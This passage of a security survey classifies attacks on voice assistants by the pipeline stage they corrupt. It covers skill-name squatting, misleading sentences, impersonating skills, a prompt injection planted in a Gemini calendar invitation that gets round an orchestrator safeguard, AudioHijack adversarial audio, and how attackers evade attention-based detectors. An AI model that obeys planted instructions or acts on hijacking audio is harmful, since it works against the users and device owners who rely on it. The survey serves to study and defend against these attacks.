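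The argument for Ji's placement starts from the fact that the recogniser made the same mistake before the attack. Zhang, Mi and colleagues noticed that a misrecognised name still opened the right skill if it sounded close enough and no other skill had registered the wrong version, because language understanding corrected the error. Once the attacker registers the wrong version, the assistant finds an exact match and stops correcting. The attacker's entry therefore affects only the choice of skill.

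True homophones strengthen this argument. "Sail" and "sale" sound the same, so a recogniser given only that word cannot tell which spelling is right. "Sale" is a correct transcript of the audio even if the user meant "sail". The assistant can resolve the ambiguity only by working out which skill the user wants, which is the job of language understanding.

It therefore makes sense to divide the family. Names that differ by a speech sound belong to the audio-to-text stage, while true homophones and names with extra words belong to the text-to-intent stage. The division is useful to defenders because better speech recognition can help with the first group but not the second.

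Even this division assumes that the recogniser works independently of the skill catalogue, which may not be true. Alexa never transcribed "boil" correctly and usually wrote "Boyle", yet requests for a skill called Boil never opened one called Boyle. Kumar and colleagues had collected the transcripts through a skill that was already open. They suspect that Alexa considers fewer possibilities when choosing a skill, which would explain why some other pairs failed more often in the skill test than in ordinary transcription. If the list of skill names influences the transcript, a new skill can cause the transcription error as well as exploit it.

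### Sentences that mean something else

In a missense attack, people hear an ordinary sentence unrelated to the command it triggers. The version aimed at language understanding is the clearest example of a text-to-intent attack, because it can work even when the transcript is perfect. In *Black-Box Attacks via the Speech Interface Using Linguistically Crafted Input*, Bispham, Janse van Rensburg and colleagues (2020) also assign it to this stage, and assign attacks that use nonsense words to speech recognition.

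Bispham and colleagues demonstrated the attack in 2019 on a dummy banking skill for Alexa, modelled on Capital One's. The skill could report a balance, list transactions and pay a bill. The researchers gave it eight sample sentences for each function and switched on the fallback that rejects unlikely input. They then wrote sentences by hand that kept some of a sample's words or its grammar but changed the meaning.

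Bispham (2020), in *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, distinguishes two methods. In word substitution, the attacker replaces part of a command. "How much ice-cream do I have" differs by one word from the sample command "how much money do I have", and the skill replied with the balance. In a word transplant, the attacker puts words from a command into a new sentence where they have a different meaning. "I have spent my life doing this" produced a list of transactions, and "She didn't clear off on my account" triggered a bill payment.

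The 2019 study reports six successful sentences and two examples of failures, "The bill was passed" and "I lost my balance on the bank", but no overall success rate. One success, "How much dough do I have", is barely an error, since "dough" is slang for money. Another used "currant" for "current", so it may also have depended on the transcript.

The study did not test the sentences on listeners either. Bispham and colleagues argue from research on language that people would not notice the hidden command, because they settle on the intended sense of a word without becoming aware of its other senses. This is plausible for a single sentence in a conversation, but less so when a loudspeaker suddenly plays a sentence about how somebody has spent their life, especially if the assistant replies with a list of transactions.

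Bispham's thesis continued the work with a pilot and a larger experiment. In the pilot, transplants triggered commands more effectively than substitutions, so the larger experiment used only transplants.

The 2019 demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. It left out saying the wake word and opening the banking skill, both of which a real attacker would have to do. It also used only eight samples per function, while the real Capital One skill had many more and Amazon trained Alexa's built-in functions on large numbers of actual requests. More samples should help the classifier separate real commands from unrelated sentences, although the study did not test this.

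### Searching for misunderstood phrasings

Writing such sentences by hand is slow. Zhang, Xu and colleagues automated the search for a related weakness, the small slips people make when speaking to an assistant. Their program, LipFuzzer, alters a skill's published commands in ways that people plausibly would. The team collected 498 observations about slips in pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar from linguistics and English teaching. They turned these into rules, such as swapping one word ending for another, and estimated the probability of each from recordings of volunteers.

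The program applies only the more probable rules, because there would otherwise be too many possible changes to manage. It then plays the altered command in a synthetic voice and checks whether the assistant still finds the right skill. With the improbable changes removed, the assistant failed to find the right skill for 59.5% of the altered commands, compared with 42.5% when they were included. The program found an average of 9.57 variations per command, compared with 2.12 for 60 people with some technical background who were asked to think of likely slips.

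LipFuzzer generated potentially troublesome phrasings for 26,790 of 32,892 Alexa skills and 2,295 of 2,328 Google skills. The researchers tested samples on real devices and counted 71.5% of 1,000 Alexa skills and 29.5% of 200 Google skills as vulnerable. These figures overstate the immediate danger, because a skill counted as vulnerable if Alexa replied that it could not find the skill, which is only an inconvenience until an attacker registers the altered name. In a small demonstration, the researchers uploaded four skills that imitated their own banking skill, and recordings of 30 users opened three of them.

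Zhang, Xu and colleagues blame the intent classifier for most such failures, and tested this by removing recognition errors. Of 312 usable recordings of people trying to use real skills, 119 did not reach the intended skill or function. Human transcribers agreed on the words in 109 of these. The team had a synthetic voice read those transcripts, checked that Alexa now transcribed them correctly, and found that 84 of the 109 (77%) still failed.

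The experiment shows that better speech recognition would not have fixed most of these requests. It is less certain whether language understanding made an error, because many speakers had said the wrong words. One asked for "Airport Security Line Waiting Time" when the skill's name ended in "Wait Times", and a good assistant should handle that difference. But if a user who means "True Bank" asks for "Truth Bank", and the assistant opens a skill with exactly that name, every stage has worked correctly.

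LipFuzzer's linguistic rules are for English. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic-Fuzzing-Based Empirical Analysis of Voice Assistant Systems of Asian Symbol Languages*, argue that these rules do not transfer well to Chinese because its structure is too different. Their program, Harmony-Fuzzer, takes its rules from speech errors, hesitations and expressions of similar meaning in collections of Chinese. Like LipFuzzer, it uses a statistical model to limit the search to the more probable changes. The team tested the results on Chinese-language assistants, designed malicious skills to match, and found that squatting is feasible on these assistants too if the attacker carefully uses particular features of the language.

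### Skills that impersonate the assistant

Once a user opens a skill, by mistake or by choice, it can deceive them about who is listening. Zhang, Mi and colleagues call this voice masquerading. It worked because Alexa and Google Assistant ran one skill at a time and passed most of what the user said to that skill.

In one form of the attack, the user asks for a different skill while a malicious one is still running. The malicious skill receives the request and impersonates the requested skill, perhaps a bank's. About a quarter of survey respondents had tried to switch skills this way. Google Assistant announced each new skill with a spoken phrase and a distinctive sound, but the researchers recorded the announcement and played it from within a skill, and participants could not tell the difference.

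In the other form, the skill says goodbye but continues to run in silence. Alexa passed the word "stop" to the skill and relied on the skill to close itself. Only "exit" made Alexa close the skill directly, and 14% of Alexa users in the survey had used that word, compared with 91% for "stop". A silent skill could stay open for at least 102 seconds on Alexa and 264 seconds on Google Assistant, and for longer if anybody spoke. The device's light would show that it was still active, but 78% of users relied mainly on other signs, such as a spoken goodbye or silence.

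The researchers' published skills recorded opportunities for these attacks but did not carry them out. Of 9,582 requests, 52 were attempts to open another skill and 485 were attempts to stop the current one.

Only the first form fits the text-to-intent stage. A request to open a bank skill is meant for the assistant, so passing it to a game is an error if language understanding should recognise such requests. In the second form, the assistant transcribes "stop" correctly, identifies the right intent and delivers it to the skill, which ignores it.

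Zhang, Mi and colleagues built a classifier that detects attempted switches by checking whether a sentence resembles the assistant's own commands more than it resembles the current conversation. On 2,200 examples, half of them attempted switches, it found 95.2% of the attempts, and 96.5% of its alerts were correct, so it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of ordinary requests. If attempted switches are as rare as in the live test, about one request in 180, most of its alerts would be false. A false alert would do little harm if the assistant only reminded the user which skill was running.

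### Naming rules and vetting

Amazon and Google could prevent much of this by refusing confusing names. In 2017, Amazon did not require names to be unique, and 66 skills shared the name "cat facts". Google rejected duplicates but accepted "walk log" alongside "work log". All the imitation skills that Zhang, Mi and colleagues submitted passed the companies' checks.

A platform can search for similar names automatically. The team's scanner converts each name into speech sounds and calculates the cheapest way to turn one name into another. The cost of replacing sound α with sound β is

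cost = 1 − [S(α, β) + S(β, α)] / [F(α) + F(β)],

where F counts how often a sound occurs in a set of words with two accepted pronunciations, and S counts how often one sound replaces the other between those pronunciations. If two sounds each occur 100 times and replace each other 20 times in each direction, the cost is 1 − 40/200 = 0.8. Sounds that never replace each other cost 1.

Among 19,670 Alexa skills, the scanner found 531 (2.7%) whose names were pronounced the same as a rival's but spelled differently. Allowing a pronunciation distance of up to 1 raised the number to 2,630 (13%). Most of these are probably coincidences, but a few are hard to explain that way. The name "me a dog fact" makes little sense unless its developer hoped to catch people who said "tell me a dog fact" and wanted the popular skill "dog fact".

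Checking names does not control what a skill does later, because skills run on their developers' own servers and a developer can change one after it has passed. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, a 2021 study of 90,194 skills from seven of Amazon's national stores, confirmed this weakness. It also found that anyone could publish a skill under any company's name, so checking the developer's name would give users little protection. Threatpost (2021) reported that Amazon rejected the study's security claims.

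Another approach is to protect each user separately. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) tested such a defence with data from 116 users. The defence secured 90.83% of the skills a user would need, but it also let through 19.83% of the skills it should have blocked (its false acceptance rate).

All these measurements date from 2017 to 2022, so they cannot show how often the attacks would succeed on the assistants of 2025 and 2026. Squatting requires an assistant that opens third-party skills by spoken name, without confirmation, from a catalogue in which strangers can register similar names. Removing any of these conditions prevents the attack, even if the recogniser still makes errors. Where they all remain, the attack probably still works, but not necessarily with the same words. When Bispham repeated her tests of nonsense commands on Google Assistant after six months, some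 commands had stopped working and others that had failed now worked. Retraining is likely to change which skill names can be confused in the same way, but some will probably remain confusable.

The results for longer names are the least likely to carry over, because they depend on one matching rule. An assistant that uses a large language model to choose a skill should easily recognise "please" as a courtesy, but such models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

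## Assistants in which one model does several stages

In some voice assistants, a large language model replaces the conventional intent classifier but still reads a transcript. In others, an audio-language model takes the audio directly and produces a reply or an action, so there may be no transcript to check for errors.

### How the two designs work

A large language model receives a description of the available tools, such as a calendar or a light switch, and works out which of them a request needs, rather than choosing from intents that developers listed in advance. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini assistants worked this way in early 2025. One language model, the orchestrator, broke each request into tasks and gave them to agents, each with tools for one service, such as Google Calendar or Google Home. The agents returned their results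 as text, which the orchestrator read before continuing.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of feeding audio into an audio-language model. Some systems convert the audio into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much as language models divide text into pieces of words. Others convert it into continuous numbers in the space where the language model represents text, and hybrids do both. The language model then processes the audio together with any typed text. Because the model doesn't need a transcript, it can reply faster and take account of tone and pace.

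### What Amazon, Google and Apple have disclosed

Amazon describes Alexa+, which it introduced in early 2025, as an architecture that connects several large language models to services and devices. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, Alexa+ sends each request to a suitable model, and the models include Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. The podcast Automated (2026) puts the number of models at more than 70. This is compatible with the first design. However, VentureBeat reported in April 2025 that Alexa+ also uses the speech encoder from Nova Sonic, Amazon's unified speech model. An encoder turns audio into an internal representation rather than words, so parts of Alexa+ may be closer to the second design.

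Google's clearest example of the second design is Gemini Live, its feature for open-ended conversation. In March 2026 it ran on an audio model that recognises pitch and pace (Wu and Ding, 2026, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*). The Gemini app has since moved to a newer model that can also call tools (Google, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*). On home speakers, Gemini Live is gaining the ability to control devices during a chat (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*). It is unclear which model the speakers use, or whether ordinary commands outside Live are converted to text first. The older Google Assistant will stay on home devices until August 2027.

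In June 2026, Apple announced Siri AI and promised a public beta later in the year. It combines language models on the device and on servers with an orchestrator that can access apps and personal data. Apple built the models with Google, and its most capable on-device model handles both dictation and Siri's voices. It is unclear from this whether the model that acts on a spoken request receives audio or text.

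### Instructions planted in a calendar

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from data, so the model may follow instructions in text that it should treat only as data. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and controls the whole input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who can alter only the data, such as an email that the assistant will later read.

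Nassi and colleagues used indirect prompt injection to make Gemini operate devices in a home. They sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in the event's title. When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar agent returned this title along with the others. The title imitated the end of the calendar data, followed by new instructions for Gemini to act when the user next said something like "thanks". After the victim thanked it, Gemini turned on the boiler, opened the windows or switched on the lights, depending on the invitation.

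The delay got around a safeguard that let only the orchestrator start an agent. The calendar agent could not call the home agent itself, but the orchestrator read the calendar agent's output and, at the next turn, treated the planted text as the user's request.

Nassi and colleagues recorded 14 such attacks on video, using their own accounts, but did not report success rates. An attacker needs the victim's email address, and the invitation has to appear in the victim's calendar, which depends on the account's settings. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the videos show them working on its products. After the researchers reported the attacks in February 2025, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers had rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, on a scale adapted from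 car security, and judge that defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

### Whether planted text causes a text-to-intent error

In the calendar attack, the assistant correctly understands the request for upcoming events and retrieves them. Its first wrong output comes when it interprets "thanks" as a reason to open the windows, which the user did not want. Under the working rule, this is a text-to-intent error.

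The objection is that the text-to-intent stage, as defined so far, receives a transcript, but the harmful text reached the model through the calendar. The home-device attacks ran in the Gemini mobile app, and the planted instructions referred to words the user "types", so the attacks did not depend on speech. An attack that works equally well on a typed chatbot is arguably not an attack on a voice assistant's conversions.

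Skill-name squatting is a precedent for keeping the attack in this stage, because the attacker's text there also comes from the skill catalogue, not from sound. It therefore makes sense to define the stage's input as all the text the language model reads, and to record separately how the attacker's text got there.

Unlike a squatting skill's name, which is in the catalogue before the user speaks, the planted calendar title arrives because the assistant carried out an earlier request. Execution therefore feeds text back into language understanding, which creates a loop in the pipeline, so "first stage" has to mean first in time.

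The first error also explains only part of such an attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) analyzes a related demonstration in which an invitation led Google Assistant to open Zoom and stream video of the victim. It divides the attack into successive steps: the injection gives the attacker entry, a false role causes the model to exceed its task, and the assistant's permissions let the attack spread to another app. The four-stage classification covers how the assistant came to misunderstand the user, but not how much damage its permissions then allowed.

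### Audio that takes over the model

Much of the research on attacking audio-language models concerns jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a harmful answer that the model should refuse. Chen, Wang and colleagues list examples from 2024 and 2025 that use spoken versions of written jailbreaks, edited speech or calculated disturbances. In all of these, the attacker controls what the user says. Their own attack, AudioHijack, is closer to the calendar attack because the attacker can change only a recording that somebody else gives the assistant, such as music or meeting audio.

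AudioHijack uses adversarial examples to change the model's reply instead of a transcript. The altered recording makes the model produce text that the attacker chose, such as a call to an email tool, and the model acts on it as if the user had asked for it. The attacker cannot know what the user will ask, so the team prepared each recording against many sample requests. They also trained it to attract the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the output. In a comparison on one model, recordings prepared for many requests succeeded in more than 77% of trials with new requests, while those prepared for a single request succeeded in 18% to 65%, depending on the target behaviour and the version of the attack.

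The team tested 13 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, all of which they ran themselves. They supplied the recordings as files and tested with requests they had not used to prepare the attack.

- For behaviours that did not involve tools, such as refusing a request or giving false information, average success rates ranged from 84% to 94%.
- For unauthorised use of tools, tested on three models, the averages ranged from 79% to 96%.

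SpeechGPT was much harder to attack, with success rates of 15% to 42%. It represents audio with only 1,000 different tokens, while two similar models use more than 16,300, so an attacker has fewer possible changes to make. A two-step attack on the user's calendar and email succeeded against another model, Voxtral-Mini, in only 59% of trials, because the model often asked for confirmation before sending the message.

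Recordings prepared on local models also triggered unauthorised tool use in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials on three commercial models from Microsoft and Mistral AI. The tests favoured the attacker, because the team sent only recordings that had already succeeded locally, and two of the three targets were hosted versions of the models used to prepare them. The third target, which had the lowest rate, shared its audio encoder with a local model but had a different language model. The tests did not cover phones, smart speakers or complete assistants, so they do not show that AudioHijack would work on Alexa+, Siri or Gemini for Home.

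The evidence that people would not notice the change is also indirect, because the researchers did not test any listeners. AudioHijack disguises the change as the natural echo of a room. The remaining difference was at least 28.6 dB below the recording, or less than 4% of its amplitude, but the researchers measured this against a version that already had an echo.

They also tried several defences, mostly adapted from defences against written prompt injection.

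| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Warn the model, with examples of attacks | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most behaviours |
| Have the model compare its reply with the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of harmless recordings |
| Hide part of the audio and see whether the output changes | Equal error rate of 21% to 36% |
| Distort the audio and see whether the output changes | Little better than guessing |
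| Measure how attention is divided between the recording and the request | Caught 93% of attacks; 98% of alerts were correct |

The last defence works because the attack has to draw the model's attention away from the user's request. An attacker who knows about the defence can divert less of it. The detector then caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 points. Measuring attention also requires access to the model's internals, which the company that runs an assistant has but its customers usually don't.

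### The case for keeping the stages apart

Even without a visible transcript, an audio-language model may do the work of the separate stages one after the other. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared four such models with pipelines made of a separate recogniser, OpenAI's Whisper, and a language model. For three of them, he used the same language model that the audio model contains, or a close relative, so that differences in reasoning would not look like differences in hearing. He measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa,

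κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of answers on which two systems agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 95% of answers and chance would give 30%, κ is 0.65/0.70, or 0.93.

Ultravox reached 0.93 when sorting news stories by topic. When it and its matching pipeline both chose the wrong topic, they chose the same one 96% of the time, and in 81% of these shared errors the pipeline's transcript was correct. Those errors evidently came from reasoning about the words rather than recognizing them, even though Ultravox never printed a transcript.

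Billa also looked for words inside the models. By Ultravox's last layer, 34% of the words and word fragments he could decode appeared in the true transcript. When he erased the directions in the model's internal numbers that carried text, its accuracy on news topics fell from 82.9% to zero, while erasing an equally large random part left it at 78.9%. He concludes that the models depend on an internal form of text. But the size of the fall may overstate this dependence, because the erasure remained active while the models wrote their replies and may have stopped them from giving usable answers at all. Accuracy also fell to zero on a task with only two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%.

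If the functions remain distinct, a tester can look for the fault by giving the model the same content as text. Suppose an assistant opens the garage door while a song is playing. If typing in the lyrics does not open the door, the model probably extracted a command that was not in the audio, which is an audio-to-text error. Now suppose the user asks for a summary of a video in which somebody clearly says "open the garage door", and the door opens. If a typed transcript of the video also opens the door, the model identified the words correctly but wrongly treated them as the user's command. This is a text-to-intent error, and the same kind of prompt injection as the calendar attack.

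The test can mislead because people often give these models instructions by voice. A model might follow a spoken instruction that it would ignore in a typed document. The attack would then work only when spoken, which looks like a speech recognition error even though the model recognized every word correctly.

### The case for a single audio-to-intent stage

Not every audio-language model behaves like a pipeline. In Billa's tests, Qwen2-Audio agreed much less with its matching pipeline, with a κ of 0.54 on classifying sentences as positive or negative. The text decoded from Ultravox was also a poor substitute for a transcript. When a second copy of its language model processed that text, it reproduced Ultravox's answers on news topics, which a few keywords are enough to identify, but not on sentiment, where κ fell to 0.14. A command can depend on a single word, such as "lock" or "unlock",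 so a decoder this rough could not reliably show what the model had recognized.

These tests also used ordinary and noisy speech, not attacks. An attacker can exploit any route from the audio to the reply, including one that normal speech never takes. AudioHijack works backwards from the desired reply, so the model need not represent a false sentence at any point. In one version of the attack, models responded as though they could not perceive the recording, which is hard to describe as either a wrong transcript or a misunderstood one.

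When one model does several stages, everything from audio to intent can count as a single stage. An attack belongs to this stage if the audio is accurate but the model's reply or action is wrong for the audio and the user's request. An investigator can apply this definition without seeing inside the model. However, the category is less informative because it groups a command hidden in music with one spoken clearly in a video. Comparing transcripts from two recognisers might expose the hidden command but not the spoken one, because somebody really says the words.

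The two answers are compatible if investigators treat the merged stage as the default and divide it only when tests clearly locate the fault. A transcript on the screen does not justify dividing it, since an assistant can produce one alongside its reply without using it. For example, Google began adding a separate transcription model to Gemini Live in August 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026), but this does not establish that the replies depend on its transcripts. Developers using Nova Sonic, by contrast, can use its automatic transcript to trigger tools. If they do, a wrong word in the transcript can directly cause a wrong action, and investigators can still test the audio-to-text stage.

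Merging these two stages leaves the sound-to-audio stage unchanged, because an ultrasonic command still corrupts the recording before any model receives it. Speaker recognition can also remain a separate branch. An audio-language model receives the speaker's voice as well as the words, but it may make little use of the voice. Billa found that information about pitch and loudness was still present in the last layers of the two models he examined, yet erasing it lowered Ultravox's accuracy at recognising emotions by only about 3 percentage points. Pitch and loudness are not the same as identity, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will distinguish its owner's voice from one in a video just because it receives both.

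## Attacks that corrupt no stage, several stages or a stage outside the four

The working rule assigns an attack to the first stage whose output is wrong. Some attacks succeed even though every stage's output is right, and others need two separate errors.

### Ordinary commands from the wrong source

In April 2017, Burger King aired a television advertisement that ended with an actor saying "Okay Google" and asking what the Whopper burger was. Google Home speakers in viewers' homes answered by reading from the Whopper's Wikipedia page. Burger King had recently replaced the page's text with advertising copy, according to *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy* (Price, 2017).

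The smart speakers correctly recorded the audible speech, transcribed it and identified the intent it expressed. However, they had no authorisation step to check whether the person speaking was allowed to give the command.

IOL's *Burger King ad threatens to renew debate* reported that about three hours after the advertisement first ran, the speakers began to light up but stay silent. They still answered a person who asked the same question, so Google had apparently blocked the sound clip itself, according to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017). Burger King then ran versions with altered audio, and a company spokeswoman quoted by the Las Vegas Review-Journal said that these triggered the speakers again despite the block.

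Ji classifies malicious commands in plain speech as attacks on speech recognition, but under the working rule they don't belong there, because the transcript is correct. They could instead be classified as audio-to-identity errors, since the assistant fails to notice a stranger, but an assistant without speaker recognition has no such stage. If the missing stage counted as an error, nearly every attack on that assistant, including DolphinAttack, would also belong to audio to identity. It is clearer to keep missing authorisation as a separate category.

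Lei, Tu and colleagues (2017), in *The Insecurity of Home Digital Voice Assistants*, tested an Amazon Echo Dot that had no speaker check. It answered volunteers of different ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds, and five synthetic voices at four speeds. It also accepted commands from a Bluetooth loudspeaker up to 8 m away with nobody nearby. Companies that made connected locks and lights added no check because they assumed that any command from Alexa was legitimate. Authorisation was missing both in the assistant and in execution, the step after the four conversions.

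Lei and colleagues proposed that the device accept commands only when changes in the Wi-Fi signal show that somebody is moving indoors. This could stop a command played in an empty house, but probably not the Burger King television advertisement, because its viewers were at home.

In some cases, the classification depends on how the owner has set up the device. In 2016, a man in Missouri watched his neighbour unlock his front door from outside by shouting a command to Siri on an iPad in the living room, according to Sophos News' *Siri opens “smart” lock to let neighbor walk into a locked house* (2016). It is unclear whether the iPad was checking for its owner's voice. If it was, it mistook the neighbour for him, which is an audio-to-identity error. If it wasn't, every stage worked correctly.

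Apple recommended a passcode. Alexa's connection to the same brand of lock let users lock the door by voice but not unlock it, as Fortune (2016) reported. Neither measure makes any of the four conversions more accurate.

The dollhouse incident of January 2017 is harder to place. A San Diego television presenter, discussing a six-year-old who had ordered a dollhouse through her parents' Echo, said he loved the girl "saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'". *Amazon Echo’s Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* (Hackett, 2017) reports that some viewers complained that their own Echos then tried to buy one. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (Liu, Kapadia and Williamson, 2023) describes this incident alongside the Burger King advertisement, but the presenter had not given a command. The first error was in the transcript if an Echo transcribed "ordered" as "order",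 or in text to intent if it transcribed the sentence correctly and still took it for a request.

The incident may also have been less serious than it sounded. The presenter did not think any purchase went through, and the fact-checking site Snopes found no confirmed orders. Amazon told Snopes that a buyer had to confirm each purchase by saying "yes".

### Devices that obey their own loudspeakers

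An attacker can also use the assistant's own loudspeaker. Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa Versus Alexa*, showed that an Amazon Echo carries out commands in audio it is playing itself. A malicious skill can open an internet radio station that plays the commands, which lets the attacker control many devices remotely. The audio can also come from a phone or laptop connected over Bluetooth. The attacker must then be close to the Echo, but pairing took only 25 seconds on average and required no PIN.

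Long commands often failed at first because, as in the NUIT tests, the device lowers its volume after the wake word. While testing, Esposito and colleagues came across a second flaw that kept the volume up. They measured its effect on a third-generation Echo Dot, playing each command about 12 times in each of three positions. In their most effective synthetic voice, a command to dial a phone number never worked without the flaw. With it, the command worked in more than 90% of attempts when nearby objects reflected the sound, but in just over half when the Echo stood in the open.

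The team then used both flaws against their own accounts. They controlled the lights in 14 of 15 attempts, changed a linked calendar in 8 of 9 and called a number of their choice in 11 of 15. All five attempted purchases went through, though one was for the wrong product. The 99% success rate that the paper highlights applies only to an Echo closely surrounded by objects.

The attack is easy to overhear. In a study of three households, everyone in the same room heard the commands, but nobody farther away than the next room did. An attacker would therefore do best to wait until the owner was out or asleep. The researchers also ran a skill that impersonated Alexa, and it intercepted all 41 requests people made. Everyone noticed that the replies were slow, but only one person was suspicious enough to restart the device.

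Amazon rated the flaws medium severity and aimed to release fixes in December 2021. HotHardware's *Hey Alexa Go Hack Yourself* describes an informal attempt to make Google's speakers act on commands they played themselves. The attempt mostly failed, but it turned some lights on and off.

Alexa versus Alexa fits the category of missing authorisation, because the Echo accurately records, transcribes and understands audible speech that it plays itself. However, a device has access to the audio it is playing and could be designed to ignore it. Esposito and colleagues suggest this, and think the Echo Dot may already have a similar safeguard, though they could not confirm it. If the Echo is supposed to ignore wake words from its own loudspeaker, responding to one is an audio-to-text error.

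Malware did the same on phones years earlier. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities of Voice Controlled Systems* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2018) describes GVS-Attack, a 2014 Android program that needed no special permissions. It waited until nobody seemed to be nearby, then played a command through the phone's loudspeaker. Another 2014 attack, A11y, recorded the owner's voice and replayed it to the phone. In 2017, Alepis and Patsakis extended the idea to commands that require several exchanges with the assistant.

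Gong and Poellabauer group all three as attacks on the operating system. The working rule separates them by what the assistant got wrong. When a phone that does not check voices accepts a synthetic command, the failure is missing authorisation, while a recording that passes a voice check causes an audio-to-identity error.

Malware with more extensive permissions might not need to play any sound. Gong and Poellabauer mention that it could feed an audio file directly into the microphone's input. In a silent room, the microphone would correctly record silence, but the recogniser would receive a command. The operating system would have replaced the microphone's correct output before it reached the next stage, so the fault would lie outside the four conversions.

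### Attacks that need more than one error

Ultrasound hides a command from people nearby but doesn't make it sound like the owner, so an attacker who also needs to pass a voice check can transmit a cloned voice by ultrasound. CPO Magazine describes this combination, and the commands in SUAD, the 2025 tabletop attack, also imitated the owner. The microphone makes the first error by turning an inaudible signal into audible speech. Speaker recognition makes the second by attributing that speech to the owner, and it would do the same if the attacker played the clone aloud.

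An attacker can also try to deceive speech recognition and speaker recognition with a single recording. In Carlini and Wagner's method, this would mean adding a second loss:

minimise |δ|² + c₁ · ℓ_text(x + δ, t) + c₂ · ℓ_speaker(x + δ, s),

where t is the false transcript, s is the owner's identity, and c₁ and c₂ set the weight of each aim. Both models receive the same accurate audio, so the attack belongs to both stages.

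A second condition usually makes success less likely. If a recording fooled the speech recogniser in 60% of plays and the speaker model in 50%, and the results were independent, it would fool both in 30%. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because the two models often use the same features and background noise affects both. Ji warns that the models' internal representations can also become confused with each other. He calls the resulting false matches "wormholes". For example, one person's words may match another person's voiceprint, or "hello" may be recognised as "open the door".

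For attacks like these, a label based only on the first error leaves out useful information. Calling the cloned ultrasonic command a sound-to-audio attack, for example, hides the failure of speaker recognition. This attack also can't be labeled by a single decisive error, the one whose correction would have stopped it, because correcting either the microphone or the voice check would have been enough. Which errors are decisive also depends on the command. If the assistant tells anyone the weather, a request for the forecast needs only the microphone's error.

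It is better to label an attack with every stage that introduces a new error, in order, and to use the first stage alone only when a count requires one label per attack.

Lyexa, a 2019 attack that Esposito and colleagues compare with their own, shows why an error passed on from an earlier stage should not count as corruption of a later one. A malicious device near the assistant interferes with the user's command and uses ultrasound to add a request for the attacker's skill. The assistant opens the wrong skill only because the transcript contains a request for it by name. Language understanding has worked correctly, so the attack belongs to the sound-to-audio stage.

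An attack can also exploit both missing authorisation and an error. Gong and Poellabauer suggest that malware like GVS-Attack could play an adversarial example instead of a plain command, so that anyone who overheard it would notice nothing unusual. Esposito and colleagues tried this on an Echo with songs made using the published Devil's Whisper software. In their best test, only 2% of the samples made the Echo carry out a complete command.

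### False activations and jamming

An assistant that mistakes another phrase for its wake word makes an audio-to-text error. This usually happens by accident. PSA Certified's *Smart Speaker Security*, an industry source, cites up to 91% of users reporting false activations. That figure suggests the problem is widespread, but it doesn't measure how often each user experiences it. An attacker can also cause the error deliberately, for example through time-scale modification.

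A device that wakes when somebody on television says "Alexa" has made an error only if it is supposed to recognise when somebody is talking to it, as well as detect the word.

Jamming has the opposite effect and stops the assistant from responding. Sagi, Sankar and Roedig (2024), in *Personal Voice Assistant Wake Word Jamming*, found that a well-timed 2-millisecond signal can reliably prevent activation. A person would probably still understand the word despite such a brief interruption, so this is an audio-to-text error. If the noise is so loud that nobody could make out the word, missing it is not a detector error. A signal that overloads the microphone corrupts the sound-to-audio stage.

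Cheng and Roedig (2022) say in *Personal Voice Assistant Security and Privacy* that acoustic denial of service deserves more attention. The term describes the attacker's aim, so it can cover attacks that cause errors in several stages or in none. Cutting a smart speaker's internet connection also makes the speaker useless without causing a conversion error, because the audio never reaches the company's servers.

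Jamming can also protect people from unwanted recording. *Towards reactive acoustic jamming for personal voice assistants*, by Cheng, Bagci and colleagues, proposed a device that listens for wake words and jams the assistant when it detects one. The error occurs in the same stage whether an attacker or a guest who does not want to be recorded causes it.

### Backdoors in speech recognition

Backdoors can also target speech recognition, where the trigger produces a transcript the attacker chose. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* lists a 2021 attack of this kind that succeeded at least 99% of the time. The survey describes backdoors as inaudible signals embedded in music clips or voicemail, but that description would also fit many adversarial examples, which do not require access to training.

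The survey discusses backdoors under speech recognition, which does not suit all of them. *GDBack* (2026), for example, attacks speaker identification.

The type of trigger does not determine the stage either. Some backdoors use an ultrasonic trigger, but they do not necessarily attack the microphone. If the microphone records the ultrasound accurately and the model responds to it, the only error is in the model.

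### Attacks that only observe

An eavesdropper can learn what somebody asked an assistant without changing any of its outputs, so such an attack falls outside a classification based on errors. *Fingerprinting Encrypted Voice Traffic on Smart Speakers with Deep Learning* (2020) studies how an observer can identify voice commands from a speaker's encrypted internet traffic. Ji also treats privacy separately from the security of the voice system, and counts unauthorised recording and the use of speech to infer personal information as privacy issues.

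This exclusion does not apply to every attack that harms privacy. In Alexa versus Alexa, the attacker can make an Echo call her phone so that she can listen to the room. That attack still belongs under missing authorisation, because it depends on the Echo accepting a command it should have rejected.

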